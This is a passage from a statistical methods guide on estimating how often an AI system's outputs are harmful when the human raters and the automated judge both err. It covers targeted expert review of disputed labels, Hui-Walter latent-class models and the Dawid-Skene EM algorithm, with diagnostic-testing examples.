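When the judge and the rater both mark an output as harmful, they are nearly always right. But when only the rater marks it as harmful, the rater is usually wrong. This small group of outputs contains 95% of the raters' false alarms.

Under Neyman's rule, the raters would label 543 of the outputs the judge passed and mark only six or seven as harmful. Having an expert review the marked outputs would cost about $325 and lower the expected estimate from 2.9% to 1.95%. Even if the $325 came out of the original $5,000, the standard error would be about 0.26 points, almost the same as with perfect raters. An evaluator who has only a few hours of expert time should use them to review these outputs.

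The batch should also include some outputs that the rater called harmless, so that the expert can't infer the rater's verdict. The most useful of these are the ones that the judge flagged, because they can reveal harm that the rater missed. If raters miss 5% of harmful outputs, about 1.8% of the outputs that the judge flagged and the rater called harmless are actually harmful. If raters miss 30%, about 10% are.

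All this depends on the expert being right. Walter and Irwig caution against assuming that a senior clinician never errs, because that assumption biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Adding one of the psychiatrists as a final tier would mean adopting that person's standard on the topics where the psychiatrists disagreed. It would be better to have several experts write down a rule for the disputed cases first.

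### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

Statisticians have also tried to estimate each grader's error rates without a perfect grader to compare against. They use latent-class methods, in which they treat each output's true status as unknown, or latent, and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among graders.

Hui and Walter showed how to do this with two tests and two populations. Each person's results fall into one of four combinations, whose shares must add up to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers. The two populations together provide six, and there are six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. The method requires the disease rates to differ, each test to have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests to err independently.

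The method was tried on two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a sanatorium study. The estimated infection rates were 2.7% in the school district, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and 72% in the sanatorium study. The two tests had estimated false-alarm rates of 0.7% and 1.6%. Their estimated miss rates, 3.4% and 3.1%, were close to those in patients with laboratory-confirmed disease.

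That comparison doesn't check the false alarms, which matter most at a 2.7% rate. The example also may not meet the assumption of independence. Hui and Walter consider that assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests looked for a skin reaction.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate a separate set of error rates for each observer. The algorithm starts with a provisional guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

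1. Estimate each rater's error rates as if the current guesses were correct.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful.

The cycle stops when the numbers stop changing. In the running example, an output that two of the three raters mark as harmful has a 90% chance of being harmful, while one that only a single rater marks has a 0.5% chance.

With only one population, the method needs at least three raters per output. Three raters produce seven independent numbers, which are exactly enough to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and the rate, with none left to test whether the raters err independently. Labelling every output three times also limits a $5,000 study to 333 outputs, of which about seven would be harmful.

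Suppose two raters label the ordinary and sensitive prompts from earlier, whose harmful-output rates are 0.5% and 15.5%. If the sample is large enough and the raters' errors are independent, Hui and Walter's method recovers the true overall rate of 2%. If the raters' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the method gives 2.5% because it counts shared false alarms as harm, though this is still closer to the true rate than the uncorrected estimate of 2.9%.

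Unequal error rates do more damage. Suppose the raters' false alarms are independent but occur on 0.5% of harmless answers to ordinary prompts and 5% of those to sensitive prompts. The uncorrected rate is 2.8%, and the method raises it to 3.2%. Sensitive prompts probably produce more borderline answers, so this failure is likely in practice.

Researchers in diagnostic testing have found similar problems. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 patients, half of them infected. Wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased the estimated error rates. Treating one imperfect test as perfect also biased them, making the other tests' specificity look at least 10 percentage points too low. They recommend allowing for dependence even when it may not exist, because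 doing so reduces precision only slightly.

It is hard to tell from the data which graders share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The usual checks identified that pair only 10–12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the other two tests half to two thirds of the time. The models also tended to underestimate the disease rate, since a patient whom both tests miss looks healthy. When harm is rare, shared false alarms would usually make the estimate too high instead.

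Newer models can include dependence directly. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found large improvements when the model included the right pairs of dependent tests. When the dependence was complicated, models that left the software to identify the pairs often failed to converge.

An evaluator could still use a latent-class model to spot a rater whose labels look unusual, then send some of those labels to an expert. But for estimating the harmful-output rate, it is cheaper to review the six or seven outputs that the rater labeled harmful and the judge didn't. This also avoids assuming that raters make errors at the same rate on every kind of prompt.
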